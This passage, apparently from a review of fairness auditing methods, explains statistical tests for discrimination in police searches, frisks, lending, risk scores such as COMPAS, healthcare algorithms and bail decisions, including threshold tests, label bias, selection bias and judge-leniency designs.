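| Drivers | Searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
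| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rate for black drivers is only three points below the rate for white drivers, but the estimated threshold is less than half as high. For Asian drivers, the hit rate alone suggests discrimination, but the estimated threshold is close to the one for white drivers.

In Raleigh, the outcome test suggested discrimination against white drivers, because searches of white drivers found contraband less often than searches of black drivers (13% against 16%). Yet officers searched black drivers more often (4% against 2%), and the threshold test estimated that they did so when the chance of finding contraband was only 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. The tests probably disagreed because some black drivers were obviously carrying contraband. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to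 a search because an officer had seen something suspicious, and such searches found contraband 52% of the time statewide. These easy cases would raise the average hit rate even if officers also searched many black drivers on little evidence.

Search and hit rates alone cannot determine the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which officers search 71% of one group with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of another with a hit rate of 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well if risk varies more widely in the second group. The same data can support opposite conclusions about which group faces discrimination.

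The threshold test needs further assumptions to choose between them. For each race in each department, it estimates the threshold and the average and spread of drivers' risk. With four races and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns but only 800 observed search and hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, and that the average and spread each combine one effect for the driver's race with one for the department. The second assumption cuts the unknowns to 606, but it also means that the difference between, say, black and white drivers takes the same form in every department, which may not be true.

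The results changed little when Simoiu and colleagues let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop in simulated data. A systematic difference in thresholds is more of a problem. If officers searched everyone more readily at night, and more of the drivers they stopped at night were black, the estimated threshold would be lower for black drivers even if they did not discriminate by race. According to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), researchers had nevertheless applied the method to tens of millions of stops.

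### Requiring two tests to agree

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine the benchmark and outcome tests so that they don't have to estimate thresholds. In lending, their robust outcome test finds discrimination against a group only if the bank approves applicants from that group less often than other applicants, and those it approves repay more often.

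If one group's applicants are generally safer, a bank using the same threshold for everyone would approve them more often, and they would repay more often. If the bank approves them less often, it must be holding them to a higher standard. If the group's applicants are generally riskier, the same threshold would mean they are approved less often and repay less often, so a higher repayment rate also implies a higher standard. The test therefore works even if no one knows which group is safer.

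Here, a group is "generally safer" if its share of the applicants with a given probability of repaying rises steadily as that probability increases, and riskier if its share falls steadily. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It fails in Simoiu and colleagues' example of drivers, where everyone at 50% risk is black and everyone at 75% is white, while both races are present at 1%. If 20% of the black drivers and 10% of the white drivers belong to their group's high-risk type, officers search black drivers twice as often and with a lower hit rate, so the combined test indicates discrimination even though everyone faces the same 10% threshold.

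Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, and found that it approximately held in each. In simulations based on these data, the test was almost always right when it reached a conclusion. The check is only approximate because they had to estimate risk without some of the information the decision-makers had, and often without outcomes for people who were turned down.

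They then examined 2.8 million stops made by 56 California police agencies in 2022. At 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband on them less often. The same was true for Hispanic people at 32 agencies. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, which can mean either that there was no discrimination or that the test missed it. The test also doesn't measure the size of the difference in standards, and Gaebler and Goel applied it only to searches, not to decisions about whom to stop.

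In about a third of the agencies, the ordinary outcome test suggested that officers searched white people on less evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research and treat it as evidence against the test. This argument is weak because they are judging a method by whether it gives the expected answer. Their proof is a better reason to prefer the combined test, as long as the proof's condition holds.

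### Which differences to adjust for

If the records are detailed enough, researchers can compare similar people directly, but it is hard to decide what makes people similar. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes.

Omitted-variable bias occurs when researchers leave out a relevant factor. If a bank considers payment history and the researchers have no record of it, they may mistake its effect for discrimination. Included-variable bias occurs when researchers adjust for a factor that the decision-maker had no good reason to use. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. Researchers who compared Black and white employees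 with the same education would have found no disparity, because they would have adjusted for the factor that caused it.

Jung and colleagues adjust for risk alone, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. They first estimated how likely each person was to be carrying a weapon, using everything officers had recorded before deciding whether to frisk the person. They then compared how often officers frisked people of different races at the same estimated risk. Officers frisked 57% of the black pedestrians they stopped and 44% of the white ones. The odds were therefore 57 to 43 and 44 to 56, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio depends on the adjustment:

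| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians' odds of a frisk, relative to white | Hispanic pedestrians' odds, relative to white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for everything in the records made the disparity look small because they included reasons such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but did little to predict weapons. Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than it was in the raw data because an estimated 2.7% of stopped white pedestrians were armed, compared with 1.5% of black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians.

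Officers may also have noticed relevant things they didn't write down. Jung and colleagues calculated that a disparity would remain even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. This is strong evidence that officers frisked black and Hispanic pedestrians more than the risk justified, but not that they did so on purpose. In simulated data where race had no direct effect on the decision, the risk-adjusted ratios were still 1.6 and 1.7, because the simulated officers relied on poor indicators of risk that were more common among black and Hispanic pedestrians.

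A single ratio can also hide how a disparity varies with risk. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black pedestrians at low risk, but frisked black pedestrians more often at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how researchers average across risk levels.

### When a single threshold is unfair

A single threshold treats people alike only if the scores distinguish well between them. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring information. Suppose 100 people in a mostly minority neighbourhood apply for loans, 50 with a 10% risk of default and 50 with a 50% risk. If the bank looks only at the neighbourhood, it gives everyone a score of 30%. The score is calibrated, because 30 of the 100 would default. If the bank lends only to people with scores below 25%, it rejects everyone, including the 50 safe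 applicants, while safe applicants in richer neighbourhoods get loans. The illegal practice of redlining worked in much the same way.

Leaving gender out of a risk score can disadvantage women. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a court that used one cut-off for everyone would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore support using gender in such scores where it improves the estimates. Wisconsin already uses it, and the state's Supreme Court has approved the practice.

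A more basic objection is that past discrimination may be one reason groups differ in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that it has contributed to differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for estimating those differences accurately. Even so, a court that treats people at equal risk alike may still be passing on an earlier injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that different thresholds for different groups can sometimes be justified, for instance if a bank's lending standards affect the distribution of wealth over generations, or if detention does more damage in one community than in another.

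*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) shows that a study's result depends on what the researchers treat as given. The paper describes three hypothetical economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors identical files for both groups and finds slight discrimination against white patients. The second has patients tell a nurse the same history and finds slight discrimination against Black patients, because the nurse describes white patients' histories as more serious. The third compares patients who have the same cancer status and finds that doctors recommend screening much less often to Black patients, who often know less about cancer in their families because their parents and grandparents saw doctors less often.

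All three can be right, because each means something different by "equally qualified". The first economist counts patients as equally qualified only when their files are identical, and so can find only direct discrimination. Systemic discrimination is a difference that comes from decisions made elsewhere, such as in the nurse's notes. Direct and systemic discrimination together make up total discrimination, the whole difference in treatment between equally qualified people. When researchers choose what to adjust for, they are therefore partly choosing which injustices to count, and if they adjust for nothing, they count the whole raw disparity as discrimination.

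Bohren and colleagues measured the two parts in an experiment with real hiring managers, who rated how likely they were to hire people for entry-level jobs. An earlier study had found that employers were less likely to consider Black applicants than equally qualified white ones. The researchers used its results to decide how much work experience each group would have gained, and created three sets of résumés:

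| Set | Names | Work experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Typically white | As white applicants would have gained |
| 2 | Typically Black | As white applicants would have gained |
| 3 | Typically Black | As Black applicants would have gained |

The difference between sets 1 and 2 measures direct discrimination, and the difference between sets 2 and 3 measures systemic discrimination. Total discrimination was about 20% of a standard deviation. Nearly all of it was systemic, and the direct part was not statistically significant. The managers knew how earlier discrimination had affected the applicants' experience but still rated the less experienced applicants lower. An ordinary name swap would have compared only the first two sets, so it would have detected almost no discrimination.

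Swapping the name on an application that includes a reference letter has the same limitation, because the letter stays the same. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that letters for female academic economists were less likely than letters for men to emphasise ability and more likely to emphasise hard work. In the published version of *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report an experiment in which gender differences in the language of such letters led to discrimination in hiring for science and engineering jobs. A language model that ignored names could still put women at a disadvantage because of the wording of these letters.

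Researchers sometimes define bias narrowly on purpose. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) wanted to measure only the bias that LinkedIn's algorithms added, not the bias of recruiters who used the site. For an algorithm that told members about new jobs, they defined qualification by the algorithm's own target, which gave most credit when a member applied and a recruiter showed interest. If recruiters ignored capable women, those women would count as less qualified, and an algorithm that predicted this correctly could pass the test. Such a test can help LinkedIn decide whether to fix the algorithm, but it doesn't show that women on the site have equal chances.

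### When equal performance is a sound standard

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask when a difference in performance between groups indicates a fault. They assume that accurate predictions for everyone serve the goal of fairness. Even then, the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform better for some groups than for others if the groups differ. What should be equal depends on how they differ:

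| How the groups differ | What should be equal |
| --- | --- |
| Some characteristics are more common in one group, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk | Performance among people with the same characteristics |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but otherwise it looks the same in both | False positive rate and recall, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| The same characteristics mean different risks in each group | How often people with the same score have the outcome, if the model makes the best use of group membership |

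The court example fits the first row. Group B has fewer people at 60% risk than group A, but the people at that risk level reoffend equally often in both groups. If an auditor weights B's people so that half are at each risk level, as in A, B's false positive rate rises from 11% to 33%, the same as A's. Kocijan and colleagues did much the same for GAP when they weighted passages by the number of names.

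A medical test can fit the second row. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 2% of another but causes the same symptoms in both. A test based on symptoms might detect 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 5% of those who don't, in either group. Equal error rates are then a reasonable requirement, and a difference would suggest that the disease looks different in the two groups or that the data are flawed. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the disease, should differ between the groups. It is 67% in the first and only 27% in the second. If the test also used each patient's group, it could make better predictions, but its error rates would no longer have to match.

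Auditors often don't know which row applies, but they can check. Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to train models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the variation in the income model's performance between racial and ethnic groups. They generally did not explain the variation for insurance, and adding race and ethnicity to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group. A gap in the insurance model's performance is therefore harder to attribute to differences in the groups' recorded characteristics.

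Adjusting for characteristics can also hide a flaw in the model. Suppose a model makes poor predictions for people with irregular incomes because its training data included few of them. Its predictions would be equally poor for such people in every group, so adjusting for income regularity would remove the gap between groups. The group with more such people would still be harmed, though, and the developers could reduce that harm with better data. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's unadjusted results alongside the adjusted ones.

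Neither set of results is reliable if a person's chance of being missing from the records depends on both their outcome and their group. A model can then be calibrated for every group in the data and still overestimate the risk for one group in the population. Auditors cannot detect this without knowing how people came to be included in the records.

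## When recorded outcomes are wrong or missing

Error rates compare a system's output with recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, but an employer's records mark only 90 of the men and 60 of the women as qualified. A classifier that accepts exactly those 150 people appears to have a recall, or true positive rate, of 100% for both sexes, even though it misses 10 qualified men and 40 qualified women.

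A perfect classifier would look unfair when measured against the same records. If they also include 100 men and 100 women correctly recorded as unqualified, the classifier would reject all 200 but accept the 10 men and 40 women wrongly recorded as unqualified. Those acceptances would count as false positives, so its false positive rate would appear to be 9% for men (10 of 110) and 29% for women (40 of 140), and an auditor would conclude that it favours women.

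Wrong labels are a smaller problem in coreference, because readers can usually check an answer by rereading the sentence. Online workers agreed with nearly all of Winogender's intended answers. Nobody can check in the same way whether a rejected applicant would have done well in a job. In hiring, credit and policing, the record also often comes from the process suspected of bias. A manager who undervalues women may write their performance reviews, a bank sees repayments only from the people it chose to lend to, and police officers decide whom to arrest.

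### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a type of software that affects millions of patients and uses predicted cost to choose who gets extra care. Such software understates the needs of Black patients because their worse access to care lowers their costs.

An ordinary audit would miss the problem. Suppose patients with a certain illness cost $10,000 a year if they have good access to care and $7,000 if they have poor access, and a hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. Even if every prediction were exactly right, the hospital would deny extra help to the patients with poor access and give it to others who were no more ill.

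Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by using a second measure of need that the software did not predict. They compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and looked for signs of uncontrolled illness. The Black patients were considerably sicker.

Correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 465 Black patients would get help instead of 177, so using cost excluded about 60% of the Black patients whom the corrected programme would have helped.

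A developer can address the cause by making the software predict illness instead of cost, but the new label needs checking too. A label based on diagnoses will miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor, so it may still understate the needs of patients with poor access to care.

### How much error would overturn a finding

Auditors often have no second measure of the outcome, but they can still run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how many records would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for tools that predict reoffending in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data show only who was arrested again.

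This probably matters more for some offences than for others. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that differences in law enforcement are not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. But surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police arrest black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

Fogliato and colleagues call people who reoffend but escape arrest "hidden recidivists". To simplify the calculation, they assume that police arrest no innocent people and that the records for black defendants are correct. Under these assumptions, all hidden recidivists are white, and their number represents how many more white reoffenders than black ones the police miss.

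In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 23% of the white defendants who had no new arrest, and missed 48% of those who had one. Take 1,000 white defendants with these error rates, and suppose that police rearrested 400 of them and that another 120 were hidden recidivists. The true error rates depend on how COMPAS had scored those 120:

| Hidden recidivists flagged by COMPAS | True false positive rate | Reoffenders missed |
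| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the 120 | 29% | 60% |
| 48 of the 120 (40%) | 19% | 51% |
| All 120 | 4% | 37% |

In the records, COMPAS has a lower false positive rate for white defendants than for black defendants, and it misses a larger share of white reoffenders. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the people whose reoffending went unrecorded. The true gap in missed reoffenders is smaller than the recorded one only if it flagged more than 52% of them. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one gap must be larger than it appears. If COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of them, both gaps are larger.

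Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of white defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended without it being recorded, which would make the reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Over most of the possible range, the disparities in error rates were larger than in the records. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending.

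The finding that COMPAS scores mean the same for both races is also fragile. In one test of calibration, 20 hidden recidivists would be enough to overturn it if they all scored 8 out of 10. That is the worst case, but 30 would be enough even if police missed at most a tenth of white reoffenders at any score. In another test, COMPAS might fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and at about 7% it would fail whatever their scores.

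Wrong records can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The tool would have been calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and their scores had been distributed in the right way. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to match the arrest records might therefore be copying a difference in policing into the tool.

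Sensitivity analysis can give a range too wide to be useful. According to the records, COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender about 69% of the time. If 12% of white defendants reoffended without it being recorded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%. Further assumptions would narrow the range, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces these limits with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

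### Which fairness criteria survive wrong labels

Some measures remain correct if the errors are random. Return to the employer, and suppose the 10 qualified men and 40 qualified women missing from the records are a random selection. A new classifier accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True recall | 80% | 80% |
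| Recall according to the records | 80% (72 of 90) | 80% (48 of 60) |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate according to the records | 16% (18 of 110) | 30% (42 of 140) |

Measured recall is correct because the people recorded as qualified are a representative sample of all qualified people. The measured false positive rate is wrong because the group recorded as unqualified includes qualified people, more of them women than men. Measured recall was wrong for the classifier that copied the records because it rejected exactly the qualified people whom the records had missed.

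Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove similar results for decision rules that a firm develops from faulty labels and then applies to real applicants:

| Error in the data | Criteria that still hold | Criteria that generally fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
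| Random unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Demographic parity, equal false positive rates | Equal opportunity |
| Scores that understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications | None in general | All three |

Demographic parity survives both kinds of wrong label because it compares only acceptance rates and ignores who is qualified.

A rule can meet its fairness criterion and still reject more qualified people because of errors in the recorded outcomes. Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of black borrowers in real credit data. Even at fairly low error rates, a lender that only maximised profit would have refused every black borrower. The fairness criteria prevented this, but they also linked the two groups' thresholds, so the lender became stricter with both.

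The assumption that errors are random is the weak point. If managers tend to overlook women who took career breaks, and the classifier learns to mark down career breaks, it will reject many of the same women. Recall measured against the managers' records would then overstate the classifier's true recall for women.

### Records that cover only some people

Often there is no recorded outcome. A bank observes repayment only on loans it has granted, and a court learns how defendants behave before trial only if it releases them. Mistaken rejections tend to persist because, as Liao and Naghizadeh point out, a firm that rejects a qualified applicant never finds out that the applicant was qualified.

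Police records can leave out the people themselves, because they cover only those whom officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this can hide discrimination in the use of force. Suppose officers see 200 white civilians and 200 from minorities. In each group, half are committing an assault and half are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but stop jaywalkers only if they belong to a minority:

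| | Stopped | Officers used force | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, assault | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Minority, assault | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Minority, jaywalking | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All minority stops | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Officers used force on 60 of the minority civilians, but would have used it on only 40 of them if they had been white. The overall rates of force, 40% for white civilians and 30% for minority civilians, wrongly suggest that officers treat white civilians more harshly. The comparison is misleading because it applies the 40% rate to white jaywalkers, whom officers would not have stopped.

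Knox and colleagues correct for this with

*true effect among minority stops = recorded difference + ρ × force rate in white stops*

where *ρ* is the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. In the example, *ρ* is one half, so the effect is −10 + 0.5 × 40 = 10 percentage points. That is 20 of the 200 stops, which matches the difference between 60 and 40.

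The method has its own assumptions:

- Officers record every stop in which they use force.
- They never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- They are at least as likely to use force in situations where they would stop anyone as in those where race affects the stop.
- They meet white and minority civilians in comparable circumstances, once researchers have adjusted for recorded factors such as the place and time.

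Knox and colleagues consider the last assumption strong and note that it cannot be tested with stop records. Their definition leaves out discrimination before the encounter, such as deciding to send more officers to minority neighbourhoods.

They applied the correction to about five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing a study by the economist Roland Fryer. Officers used force against black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times. The usual comparison implies that about 10% of these uses of force would not have happened if the civilians had been white, but the corrected figure is 39%. For handcuffing, the estimated number of such cases rose from about 10,000 to 56,000.

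The article has two corrections. *Erratum* (2020) lowers one estimate of the number of additional Hispanic civilians whom officers pushed against a wall because of their race, from at least 26 per 1,000 encounters to at least 22. *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that, because of a coding error, one table used a *ρ* of 0.35 for black civilians instead of the 0.32 given in the article. The corrected estimates differ slightly, and the conclusions are unchanged.

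The choice of *ρ* matters much more than these errors. Stop records are consistent with any *ρ* below 1, so Knox and colleagues took their value from other research. One study, which used past arrest rates as a guide to crime, implied that 32% of stops of black pedestrians were discriminatory. Another used hit rates, which infra-marginality can distort, and implied at least 34%. The correction is proportional to *ρ*. It added 29 percentage points at a *ρ* of about a third, so a *ρ* of 0.1 would have added about 9, for a total of roughly 19%. The direction of the correction is therefore more certain than its size.

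Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid estimating *ρ* by using a ratio:

*true risk ratio = recorded risk ratio × (minority-to-white ratio in stops / minority-to-white ratio in encounters)*

In the example, the recorded ratio is 30 / 40, or 0.75. There are two minority stops for every white one, but equal numbers of encounters, so the true ratio is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. This matches the ratio of uses of force, 60 to 40.

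For New York, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual comparison may understate the effect of race by a factor of 10 or more. This figure is much less certain than the formula, because no one had counted encounters and the researchers had to use population surveys instead. One survey covered an area larger than the city, and another covered the whole country. If officers patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, they see a larger share of minority civilians than a population survey suggests, and the true ratio is lower.

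### The dispute over biased samples

Knox and colleagues' argument seemed to cast doubt on many other studies, because nearly every dataset on courts or policing begins with a decision to stop or arrest someone. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020; journal version 2022), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues replied that researchers can still measure discrimination at a later stage.

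Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to charge the person. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but researchers can ask the narrower question of whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had described someone of another race. The arrest and the report already exist when the prosecutor decides, much as a résumé does when an employer reads it.

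The answer depends on a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose recorded cases are alike, a person's actual race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if told that the person was black, and to how the prosecutor would decide if told that the person was white. The condition holds if researchers have everything relevant that the prosecutor saw. It can fail if, for instance, the prosecutor read witness statements that the researchers lack and that were more common in white people's cases. Researchers also need comparable cases from both groups, which they would not have if police arrested only black people for some offence.

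In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo responded to an early version of this paper. They argue that in police stops the condition holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly. If officers stop white people only for serious behaviour but also stop minority civilians for trivial behaviour, the two groups of stopped people differ in how likely officers are to use force against them. An officer's suspicion can lead to both the stop and the force, and records seldom capture it fully.

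The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the invented example, comparing only assault stops gives force rates of 50% and 40%, which correctly measures how officers treat people they have stopped for assault. That difference accounts for 10 of the 20 extra uses of force. The other 10 were against jaywalkers who would not have been stopped if they had been white, and a comparison of force after the stop leaves those 10 out.

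Knox and colleagues' objection is strongest where one officer makes both decisions on the street, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the use of force is a difficult case. The objection is weaker when a prosecutor works from a file that researchers can also read. Even then, a finding of no discrimination would apply only to the charging decision. The file may contain a biased officer's inaccurate report, and the prosecutor may never see similar white suspects whom the officer let go.

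Better data would resolve more questions than better formulas would. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars, then linking the number plates to police records. Researchers could then see whom officers stopped and whom they did not. The design would be less useful for rare events such as shootings, which might not occur at all during a study. Knox and Mummolo returned to the subject in *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing*, published in *Science* in 2025.

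### How lenient judges reveal missing outcomes

Bail decisions offer another way to deal with missing outcomes. Judges in New York City decide which defendants to release before trial, and the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, such as failing to return to court. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. But the records include every defendant who comes before a judge, so only the detained defendants' outcomes are missing.

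Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the fact that courts assign judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees similar defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among those defendants would show the average risk of the whole group.

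No judge releases every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from the judges they observe. Suppose that judges who release 70% of Black defendants see misconduct in 31% of those they release, and that this figure rises to 34% at a release rate of 80% and 37% at 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 40% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated average misconduct risk for Black defendants. The same calculation for white defendants might give 30%.

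With these averages, researchers can work out how a judge treats people who pose the same risk. Here are invented results for one judge:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to the judge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 700 | 775 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 220 | 180 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 400 | 300 |
| Release rate among those who would | 55% (220 of 400) | 60% (180 of 300) |
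| Release rate among those who would not | 80% (480 of 600) | 85% (595 of 700) |

The overall release rates differ by 7.5 percentage points. Among people who would behave the same way, the gap is 5 points, and the other 2.5 come from the difference in risk. The method identifies how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, but not which ones.

Arnold and colleagues applied this approach to 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The researchers estimated that at least 87% of judges treated Black defendants less favourably in this sense, and that the disparity was larger among stricter judges.

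Arnold and colleagues count this as discrimination whatever its source. It may come from prejudice or from accurate beliefs about group averages, and their further analysis found evidence of both. It may also arise when judges give a factor such as criminal history more weight than its relation to misconduct justifies. When they compared only defendants with similar histories and charges, the gap shrank from 4.2 points to 3.5, which is a measured case of included-variable bias.

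The estimates depend on three main assumptions: that the assignment of judges is as good as random, that the trend continues to a release rate of 100%, and that the risk of misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone. The second is the hardest to check, since nobody observes a judge who releases everyone. The main result held under several ways of extending the trend.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by the same researchers, adapts the approach to software that recommends whom to release. Here too, an auditor has outcomes only for people whom human judges released, and random assignment of judges can supply the missing averages. A lender or employer could in principle use the same method if it assigned applicants to decision-makers at random.

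Random assignment doesn't correct wrong labels. Arnold and colleagues count both a missed court date and a new arrest as misconduct. If police are quicker to arrest Black people who are awaiting trial, the records will exaggerate their risk, and the method will tend to attribute too much of the release gap to risk and too little to the judges. The main finding held under other definitions of misconduct, but the researchers take differences in recorded misconduct as given, even where heavier policing or discrimination in housing and jobs may have caused them.
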